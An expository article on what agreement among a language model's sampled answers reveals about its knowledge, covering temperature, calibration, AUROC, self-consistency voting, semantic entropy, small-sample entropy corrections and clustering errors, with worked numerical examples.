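# What disagreement among a language model's own samples can and cannot reveal about its knowledge

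## What a sample is, and what it could mean for a model to know something

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. People use these models to answer questions, and the same question asked twice may get two different answers. Researchers use this variation by drawing many answers to one question and checking how much they agree. They treat agreement as a sign that the model knows the answer, and disagreement as a sign that it does not. Whether that inference holds depends on why the answers differ and on what it means for a language model to know something.

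### From scores to an answer

A model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, the network assigns each token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. *T* is the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. At *T* = 1 the model's own probabilities stay as they are. Lower values sharpen the distribution and higher values flatten it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-support system with only four tokens to choose from (raw scores in brackets):

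| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order (2.5) | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case (1.35) | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify (1.0) | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request (−1.0) | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The order of the tokens is the same in every column. Only the size of the lead changes.

A decoding method then picks a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token that is as long as the token's probability. Sampling picks the token whose piece the dart hits, while greedy decoding always picks the token with the longest piece. Temperature (*T*) resizes the pieces before the throw. As *T* approaches zero, the longest piece grows to fill the whole line, so sampling turns into greedy decoding. The formula cannot take *T* = 0 because it divides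 by *T*, so software that offers this setting usually switches to greedy decoding. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove the least likely tokens before sampling.

The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw might give "David" and the second, now with "David" in the text, "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "David" has probability 0.9 and "Fincher" then has probability 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.88. A sample is one complete answer drawn in this way.

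Given the same text, weights and numerical conditions, the network computes the same scores every time, as Hydari and Iqbal stress. Chance enters only when a token is drawn using those scores, though commercial services add some variation of their own, for instance from the way they batch requests. So when a hundred samples disagree, they are still draws from one fixed distribution, and the model has not changed between them. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes temperature as changing how aggressively decoding explores the distribution, but not what the model knows.

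### From strings to answer classes

Nobody who asks for the capital of France cares whether the reply is "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, handle this with a collapsing function *B*, which sends every possible output to a class of outputs that mean the same. In practice *B* can be a second language model with instructions to extract a short answer. The probability of an answer class *k*, given a prompt *x*, is the sum over all strings *z* that land in it:

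$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

These sums, one for each class, make up the answer distribution. Semantic entropy, the entropy of this distribution over meanings, is a common summary of its spread.

Grouping strings by meaning can change which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.30 and the three Paris sentences 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Greedy decoding outputs "Rome" because no other first token is as likely, even though the Paris sentences have a combined probability of 0.70. A greedy answer can therefore differ from the answer the model gives most often when sampled.

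Nobody can enumerate all strings, so researchers estimate the distribution by drawing samples and counting. If 95 of 100 samples name David Fincher, the Fincher class has a probability of about 0.95. Some outputs are hard to classify. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask where "probably heads" belongs when the classes are heads and tails. The distribution is also specific to one prompt and one set of decoding settings, so rewording the question or raising the temperature changes the probabilities.

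### The answer distribution, the belief and the truth

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street doubt that answer frequencies reveal a model's credences, so 0.70 for Paris may not mean that the model is 70% sure. Their first reason is that the frequencies depend on temperature, which the user picks, whereas a model's credences, if it has any, would lie in its weights, the numbers that training fixed. They partly answer this objection themselves by noting that *T* = 1 with no tokens cut off is a non-arbitrary choice, because it matches the conditions of training. But they still see no mechanism that would make a credence show up as a frequency of answers.

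What a sample represents depends largely on how developers trained the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the base model using example instructions and responses, human preferences or rewards that a program can check. Wagner and Abend argue that the two stages aim at different distributions, and give the example of a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A base model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" reproduces how often people write "heads" there, which might be 80%. A model tuned to predict correctly should output "heads" every time, since that guess is right most often. A well-informed believer would have a credence of 0.6 in heads, though the next toss may come up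 tails.

The same reasoning applies to facts. Suppose that the likeliest birth date for some obscure person has a 30% chance of being right, and every other date has less. A model that maximises accuracy should output that date in all its samples. The samples then agree completely, although the evidence supports a confidence of only 0.3. Wagner and Abend do not consider this gap a malfunction, and they think researchers who call it a calibration failure are making a category error. Their argument is persuasive about what post-training optimises for, but less so about the model it produces. They note themselves that developers penalise a tuned model for differing too much from the pretrained one, so its samples normally still vary somewhat. Experiments are needed to determine whether that remaining variation is still related to correctness.

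How often a model outputs a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. In an example that Wagner and Abend base on a 2022 survey, a model that mirrored opinion among American adults would output that the Earth is flat in about a tenth of its samples. That frequency may accurately reflect what people believe, but it has no bearing on the Earth's shape.

### Calibration and ranking

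Sample agreement may still predict truth, even if it is neither belief nor truth itself, and researchers grade such predictors in two ways.

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Suppose a model gives twenty answers, ten with a confidence of 0.8 and ten with 0.6. If eight of the first ten and six of the second ten are right, the score is calibrated. If only five of the first ten are right and the second group is unchanged, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.15. This average, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Calibration describes a score over a set of questions, so it doesn't apply to a single answer, and a score that is calibrated on trivia may not be calibrated on arithmetic.

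AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, all but 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

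A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point to the constant predictor. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and assigns 0.6 to every one, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad, with an AUROC of 0.5. If a score is instead 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, the AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but the score is badly calibrated because answers with a confidence of 0.98 are never right. The second defect is much easier to fix, because a developer can use some questions with known answers to map 0.98 to "almost certainly wrong", whereas no relabelling of a constant score will produce a ranking.

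### Missing knowledge and open questions

Samples can disagree because the model lacks the answer, or because the question has several. Researchers call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which leaves out the sport. "When did the series The Office end?" has one answer for the British series and another for the American one. A clear question about a niche or recent fact is an example of the epistemic kind. A model should ask for clarification when the question is ambiguous, and hedge or look the fact up when it lacks the knowledge. A model that knows the answer can also give several valid responses, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes.

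In theory, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated cleanly by pooling the answers of many models that are all plausible results of training on the same data. Lin and colleagues give the standard identity: the entropy of the pooled distribution equals the average entropy within each model (aleatoric) plus a term for how much the models differ from one another (epistemic). If every model splits its answers evenly between the two end dates of The Office, the pool is split 50/50 and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the models always answer 1962 to some question and the other half always answer 1964, the pool is again split 50/50, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

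A user, however, has only one model. With no other model to compare it to, the epistemic term is zero by construction, and the formula counts all variation among samples as aleatoric, even when it comes from ignorance. The 1962/1964 case is even worse for anyone who relies on samples, because each model gives the same answer every time and at least half of the models are wrong.

### Three senses of "knows"

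Most disputes over what models know depend on what "know" means. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers workable definitions, using the example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

In the most demanding sense, a model knows a fact if it reliably produces the answer. Calderon and colleagues use a set of questions that vary in phrasing and direction, and require more than half of the gradable responses to each question to be correct. The Oasis model fails this test.

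In a weaker sense of knowing, the model only has to recognize the right answer, either by picking it from a list or by accepting it when someone proposes it. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, partly because the answer is already in the prompt and partly because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

In the weakest sense, a model knows a fact if it encodes it, meaning that the information is somewhere in its weights, whether or not ordinary questions bring it out. Calderon and colleagues test for this by giving the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. One success in such a setting is enough to count the fact as encoded, whereas reliable production requires success on every question. They also forbid step-by-step reasoning in this test, so that an inferred answer isn't mistaken for a stored fact. *On the Tip of the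 Tongue* (2026) cites other work that reads correct answers from the network's internal states when the output is wrong. It also cites a definition by Gekhman and colleagues, under which a model knows a fact if it scores correct answers above incorrect ones.

Philosophy does not settle what it means for a model to know something. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on language models and find that the technical literature uses the word inconsistently. On the simplest reading, a model believes a proposition if it assigns it high confidence relative to the alternatives. A stricter reading adds that the model must also believe whatever follows from the proposition, and nothing that contradicts it. A model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, and a paraphrase with Hamburg, passes the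 first test on one wording but fails the second. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, object to using fixed questions at all, because these test only what someone thought to ask about. They instead score what a model lists when told to give everything it knows about a subject.

Repeated sampling on a single prompt directly tests only how reliably a model produces an answer to one wording of a question. The samples can disagree even when the model would immediately recognise the correct answer if shown it.

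### Where agreement misleads

Crossing agreement with correctness gives four cases. "Right" and "wrong" refer here to the most common answer among the samples.

| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples agree** | 95 of 100 samples name David Fincher as the director of Fight Club | Every sample repeats the same false date |
| **Samples disagree** | 40 samples name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino | Three requests for one person's birthday bring three different wrong dates |

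Two of these cases pose no problem for the method. When the samples agree on Fincher, a reader is right to trust them. The birthday case comes from a real test in which Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, but anyone who saw all three replies would know not to rely on them.

Agreement on a wrong answer does the most damage. Hobelsberger and colleagues identify it as the way a wrong answer passes a consistency check, and drawing more samples doesn't help, because they repeat the error. Scatter around a right answer is less harmful, but it raises a false alarm, and the user loses a good answer or spends time checking it. Ambiguous questions raise the same false alarm when the samples differ but each is right under some reading. Both failures lower the AUROC of sample agreement, because wrong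 answers with high agreement score above right answers with low agreement.

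## How agreement and disagreement between samples are measured

Measuring agreement requires a rule for deciding when two samples give the same answer, and a formula that turns the resulting groups into a number. The rule is easy to write for arithmetic, where it only compares numbers, and much harder to write for sentences. Most measurement errors come from this rule or from drawing too few samples.

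### Voting on a final answer

The simplest method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, mainly to get better answers. The confidence score was a by-product. The prompt contains a few worked solutions (eight for arithmetic), which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a style called chain of thought. The researchers sampled 40 solutions per question from the model. A parser took the number after "The answer is" from each one and ignored the reasoning, and the most common number became the final answer.

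One of their problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding on Google's PaLM-540B model produced the wrong answer, 60 − 20 = 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, then subtracted 20. Both arrived at the right answer, 25, so they count as two votes for one answer class.

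On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples were enough for most of this gain. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the solution's probability, adjusted for length. Accuracy was about the same, at 74.1%, because the model assigned nearly the same adjusted probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested reading a low share as a sign of low confidence. If 24 of 40 solutions give 25 as the final answer, the confidence is 0.6. The method needs answers that a parser can extract and compare, so it doesn't carry over directly to free text.

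### Checking a text sentence by sentence

A biography has no final answer to extract. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) presents a method for such texts that draws several responses to the same prompt and checks one by comparing each of its sentences with every other response. A sentence gets a low score if the other responses support it and a high score, marking it as a likely fabrication, if they contradict it. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a review, lists five ways to make the comparison: overlapping word sequences, similarity between numerical representations of the text, question answering, a model trained to detect contradictions, or a prompt to a language model.

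The test set consisted of 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people with Wikipedia biographies, with each sentence labeled for factuality. Prompting a language model worked best by a clear margin, but checking a ten-sentence text against ten other responses this way takes 100 comparisons. Scoring whole sentences is also coarse, since one sentence can give a correct birthplace and a false birth date.

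### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy as a measure for free-form answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, developed it further. Both versions have three steps.

The first step is to sample several answers to the same question. One example question in the *Nature* paper is what sotorasib, a cancer drug, targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS, but a model may sometimes answer KRAS G12D, a different mutant. Suppose that, of ten samples, six answer G12C, three answer G12D and one answers EGFR, another protein.

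The second step is to cluster the samples. One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. The procedure puts two samples in the same class only if each entails the other. Either a small classifier trained for this task or a general language model that answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" can test this. The comparison has to include the question, because a short answer such as "Paris" is not a statement on its own. In reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris". To save work, the procedure takes the samples one at a time and compares each with only the first member of every existing class. A sample that matches none starts a new class.

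The third step is to compute the entropy of the classes:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In the count-based version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of samples in class *i*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the example gives

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.898 \text{ nats}$$

The vote share for the same samples is 0.6. Unlike entropy, vote share ignores how the remaining samples are divided among other answers. A 6/4 split and a 6/1/1/1/1 split both have a vote share of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23 nats.

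Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the value of clustering with three answers about the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

The likelihood-weighted version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled strings:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)}$$

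Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of samples in class *i*, and the lower sum runs over all samples. Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers, so researchers often replace *p*(*s*|*x*) with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this length normalization has little theoretical justification. If the mean is 0.8 for each G12C sample, 0.6 for each G12D sample and 0.4 for EGFR, the class weights are 4.8, 1.8 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum gives 0.69, 0.26 and 0.06, and an entropy of 0.77 nats. The estimate drops because a likely wording counts twice, once because the model produces it more often and again because each occurrence has more weight.

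*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the class probabilities from the count-based and likelihood-based versions and found them nearly identical on average. The likelihoods helped mainly when a very rare answer appeared in a small sample. Anyone who can see only a model's text can therefore use the count-based version with little loss.

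### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. They used five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and elementary arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. The six models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers drew ten samples at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one more at temperature 0.1 as the model's answer. GPT-4 graded that answer against a reference. The researchers left out the source passages that come with some of the question sets because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

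| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability the model gives "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The classifier was a logistic regression on the model's internal states, trained on questions with known answers. Semantic entropy needs no such training. Its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

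A second experiment used biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. The researchers extracted 150 factual claims and found 45 false. They had a language model write six questions that each claim might answer, drew three new answers to every question, and averaged the entropies. Regenerating each sentence instead would not have worked, because a new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described a career, and that difference comes from the order of topics, not from doubt about the facts. The average entropy detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the system was allowed to refuse more than a fifth of the questions.

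The authors say the method detects only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, falsehoods that training rewarded, and systematic failures of reasoning. Semantic entropy is low for these errors because the model makes them consistently. Since the 0.790 was measured on all kinds of wrong answers, they regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

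They also argue that confabulations must be a main source of error, because the classifier trained on internal states could in principle catch other kinds of error too and still did worse. That inference is weak, because a logistic regression trained on a few hundred questions may just be a poor detector.

### The limits of ten samples

The count-based entropy of *N* samples can't exceed log *N*, the value it takes when every sample forms its own class. For ten samples, the maximum is 2.30 nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers has a true entropy of 4.61 nats, and one that spreads it evenly over 1,000 has 6.91, but with ten samples we can't distinguish either from a model with a few dozen answers.

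Perfect agreement in a small sample is also weak evidence that a model always gives the same answer. If all the other answers have a combined probability of *q*, the chance that none of them appears in ten draws is (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.26. Ten matching samples are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that gives some other answer up to 26% of the time. With 100 matching samples, the limit falls to 3%. Neither limit indicates whether the shared answer is right.

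Between these extremes, the estimate is too low on average. Statisticians call it the plug-in estimate because it plugs the observed shares into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. If a model has two equally likely answers, its true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Two samples agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a recent overview, notes that the likelihood-weighted version also tends to be too low. It can only assign weight to sampled answers.

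More samples would fix this, but generating them takes time and money. Kuhn and colleagues found that using more than ten samples did not significantly improve how well the score predicted errors, and ten became the usual number. A biased estimate may still rank questions well enough to flag wrong answers, but it is not accurate enough to treat as a property of the model. Some researchers avoid repeated sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states.

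### Corrections for small samples

McCabe and colleagues borrow a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. They treat answer classes as species and call the total number of classes the semantic alphabet size. If class probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then with as few as five classes, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten samples.

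The clue to what is missing lies in the classes that appear exactly once. If there are *f*<sub>1</sub> of them among *n* samples, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. In the 6/3/1 example only EGFR appears once, so coverage is 0.9. Dividing the three observed classes by 0.9 gives an alphabet size of 3.33. The Chao–Shen estimator then corrects the entropy by shrinking each observed share to make room for unseen classes and giving extra weight to rare classes, which a small sample easily misses:

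$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

With coverage *Ĉ* = 0.9, the example's entropy rises from 0.898 to 1.06 nats. The method doesn't help when all ten samples agree, which is where users would most want help. No class appears only once in that case, so estimated coverage is 1 and the entropy stays at zero. The method also fails when every sample is different, because estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues handle this second case with a hybrid that uses a graph-based count of meanings when coverage is zero and the larger of the two alphabet sizes otherwise.

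They tested the hybrid on five models with up to 12 billion parameters. Because the true entropy was unknown, they used the likelihood-weighted estimate from 100 samples in its place. On a set of biomedical questions, many of which have several correct answers, the mean squared error of a ten-sample estimate fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. The correction can overshoot when a very rare answer appears early, as it did for three questions with one model.

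Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. Instead of one estimate of the class probabilities, they keep a distribution over all the values that the probabilities could have, and average the entropy over it. The starting point is a Dirichlet prior, which acts like *α* imaginary samples in each of *K* possible classes. After *N* real samples with counts *c<sub>j</sub>*, the expected entropy is

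$$E[H] = \psi(N + K\alpha + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{c_j + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}\, \psi(c_j + \alpha + 1)$$

where *ψ* is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With *α* = 1 and two possible classes, ten agreeing samples give 0.25 nats instead of zero. The estimate depends on how many classes one assumes. For the 6/3/1 split it is 0.91 nats with three classes and 1.07 with four. Since nobody knows *K* in advance, Ciosek and colleagues learn from 200 training questions how often each number of classes occurs, and average over the possibilities.

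They also use the string probabilities better than simple weighting does. A class must be at least as probable as the distinct strings already seen in it combined. If ten samples are all the same string and the model assigns that string probability 0.97, the other answers can share at most 0.03, whereas counting alone allows them 0.26. This makes even a single sample informative. The procedure stops sampling once the uncertainty in the entropy estimate is small enough, so easy questions use fewer samples than hard ones.

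On average, the Bayesian estimate needed 59% as many samples as the standard estimators to reach the same AUROC. Its advantage is largest with the fewest samples. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for the count-based estimate. With five samples, the figures were 0.763 and 0.734. For a newer Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the two estimates performed almost equally with five samples, at 0.691 and 0.688.

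A more accurate entropy is not necessarily the best predictor of errors. When McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they detected wrong answers, their corrected entropy beat the standard versions, but two estimates of the number of meanings ranked at or near the top. Kuhn and colleagues had already found that counting meanings works fairly well. On trivia questions, ten samples had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

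In the same ranking, plain entropy over strings ranked above standard semantic entropy, the reverse of their order in the *Nature* study. The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, so the benefit of grouping answers by meaning may depend on the setting more than the *Nature* averages suggest.

### When the clusters are wrong

All these calculations take the clusters as given. In the sotorasib example, suppose two of the six correct samples add that the mutation occurs in some lung cancers. The longer answers entail the shorter ones but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test splits the six into groups of four and two. Or the classifier might miss the one-letter difference between G12C and G12D and put both answers in the same cluster.

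| Clusters found | Vote share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.898 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (one class split) | 0.4 | 1.280 |
| 9, 1 (two classes merged) | 0.9 | 0.325 |

A wrong split makes the model look less certain than it is, and a wrong merge hides a real disagreement. The merge is worse for a user, because it counts the three G12D samples as support for G12C. Splits can also mask the small-sample bias, because they raise the estimate while the plug-in formula lowers it.

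Farquhar and colleagues report that a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering wrongly separated the two, so the score marked a correct answer as a confabulation. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that requiring entailment in both directions is too strict when one answer merely adds information. For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues themselves used a looser rule that merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. No rule for "same meaning" suits every question, since this one would fix the BSkyB case but would be wrong where the exact day matters.

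Measured accuracy is high for short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 comparisons of answers to trivia questions, and the classifier was right in 92.7% of them. It was right in only 61% at a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which clustering by a language model was about 94% accurate on short factual questions. The most common error in those audits was splitting long-winded refusals into separate classes, so a model that consistently declines to answer can appear to be guessing.

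The order of the samples can also affect how they are grouped. Logical equivalence is transitive, but a classifier may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. Because the algorithm compares each new sample with only the first member of a class, starting from B puts all three together, while starting from A leaves C on its own.

Some newer methods, such as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), drop entailment and cluster by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. This takes less computation, but someone has to choose how close two answers must be to count as the same. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a higher threshold allows broader groupings, so the choice of threshold helps determine how many classes there are. McCabe and colleagues compared several settings with human groupings,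 using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Raising the cut-off distance from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the match from 0.71 to 0.27 on questions that had drawn several different answers. Two entailment methods scored 0.64 and 0.72. Embeddings may also place two answers close together when a one-letter difference makes them not equivalent.

### Graded similarity

Graph-based methods avoid the yes-or-no decision. Each sample becomes a point, and the line between two points carries a weight for how similar they are, for instance the average probability of entailment in the two directions. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain a common score of this type, which Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun proposed. It uses the eigenvalues *λ<sub>k</sub>* of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected:

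$$U = \sum_k \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

*U* works as a continuous count of meanings. If similarity is always 0 or 1, the 6/3/1 split gives exactly 3. Two samples with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings, compared with 1 if they match fully and 2 if they are unrelated. So "1998" and "1 October 1998" would raise the score only a little.

Kernel language entropy turns a similar graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues *λ* sum to one, then computes the entropy −Σ *λ* log *λ*. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes it as a strict generalization of semantic entropy. For the 6/3/1 split with all-or-nothing similarity, a suitable matrix has eigenvalues 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which again gives 0.898 nats. Kernel language entropy was at the top of McCabe and colleagues' ranking along with the two counts of meanings, but the user has to choose the matrix and a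 parameter that sets how far similarity spreads through the graph.

These choices affect which questions a system flags. Chen and colleagues used one 32-billion-parameter model and one science dataset to compare the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap they report between semantic entropy and the graph score implies that only about 24% of the questions flagged by one method were also flagged by the other, compared with 10% by chance. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, also found that the performance of single scores varied considerably between models and datasets. They combine several scores by checking how unusual each one is relative to its values on questions the model answers reliably, and flag a question when the combined evidence passes a threshold chosen to limit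 false alarms.

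## Why agreement tracks correctness, and how post-training weakens the link

Vote share and semantic entropy use only the model's own answers, so it isn't obvious why either should predict errors. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining, as a side effect, brings how often a model gives its most common answer close to how often that answer is right. Their argument doesn't extend to most post-training, which nearly every commercial chatbot has gone through, and experiments show that the match often gets worse after such training.

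### How pretraining corrects overconfidence

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower its cross-entropy loss. For a question with a known answer, this loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that followed.

Suppose that, on a large group of questions, a base model gives its favourite answer class a probability of 0.7, but that class is right for only 60% of them. The part of the loss that comes from choosing between the favourite class and everything else is

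$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696 \text{ nats}$$

If the model gave the favourite class 0.6 instead, this would fall to

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.673 \text{ nats}$$

The model can make this gain without learning any new facts, by multiplying the probability of every string in the favourite class by 0.643 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. The multiplication lowers the favourite class from 0.7 to 0.45, and the rescaling brings it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6. "Paris" and "It's Paris" keep their relative probabilities, as do the wrong answers, so the rest of the loss stays the same. An underconfident model could lower its loss by shifting probability toward the favourite class.

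Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should leave no such easy gains. A model with none left is calibrated, meaning that among questions where its most probable class has a probability of 0.7, that class is correct 70% of the time.

Calibration also makes agreement useful for ranking, as long as agreement varies between questions. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on half its questions and 0.5 on the other half, the AUROC is 0.74. A calibrated model still makes mistakes, including some that it repeats in every sample.

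### What is proved and what is conjectured

For a question *x*, let *k*\* be the most probable answer class and *c*(*x*) its probability. Let *y* be the true answer and *B* the function that assigns each text to a class. The model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence,

$$E\big[\mathbf{1}\{B(y)=k^*\} - c(x) \,\big|\, c(x)\big] = 0$$

The indicator **1**{…} is 1 when the favourite class is right and 0 otherwise. An adjustment *τ* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, and turns the model *p* into

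$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, \exp\big(\tau(c(x)) \cdot \mathbf{1}\{B(z)=k^*\}\big)$$

In the example above, *τ*(0.7) = ln 0.643 ≈ −0.44. The equivalence theorem says that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this form lowers its average loss on that set:

$$E[-\log p(y \mid x)] \le E[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)] \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

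This is because, at confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, the adjustment changes the average loss by log(1 − *c* + *ce*<sup>τ</sup>) − *aτ*. This function is convex, with slope *c* − *a* at *τ* = 0, so its minimum is at *τ* = 0 only if *c* = *a*. With *c* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.6, the slope is 0.1, and a small negative *τ* lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if it is nearly optimal in this sense.

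The theorem alone doesn't establish that any real model is calibrated. That also requires pretraining to find the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues assume it does, and cite a 2024 theorem as partial support. That theorem shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then once the loss has been minimised over slightly larger networks, those adjustments can't reduce it further.

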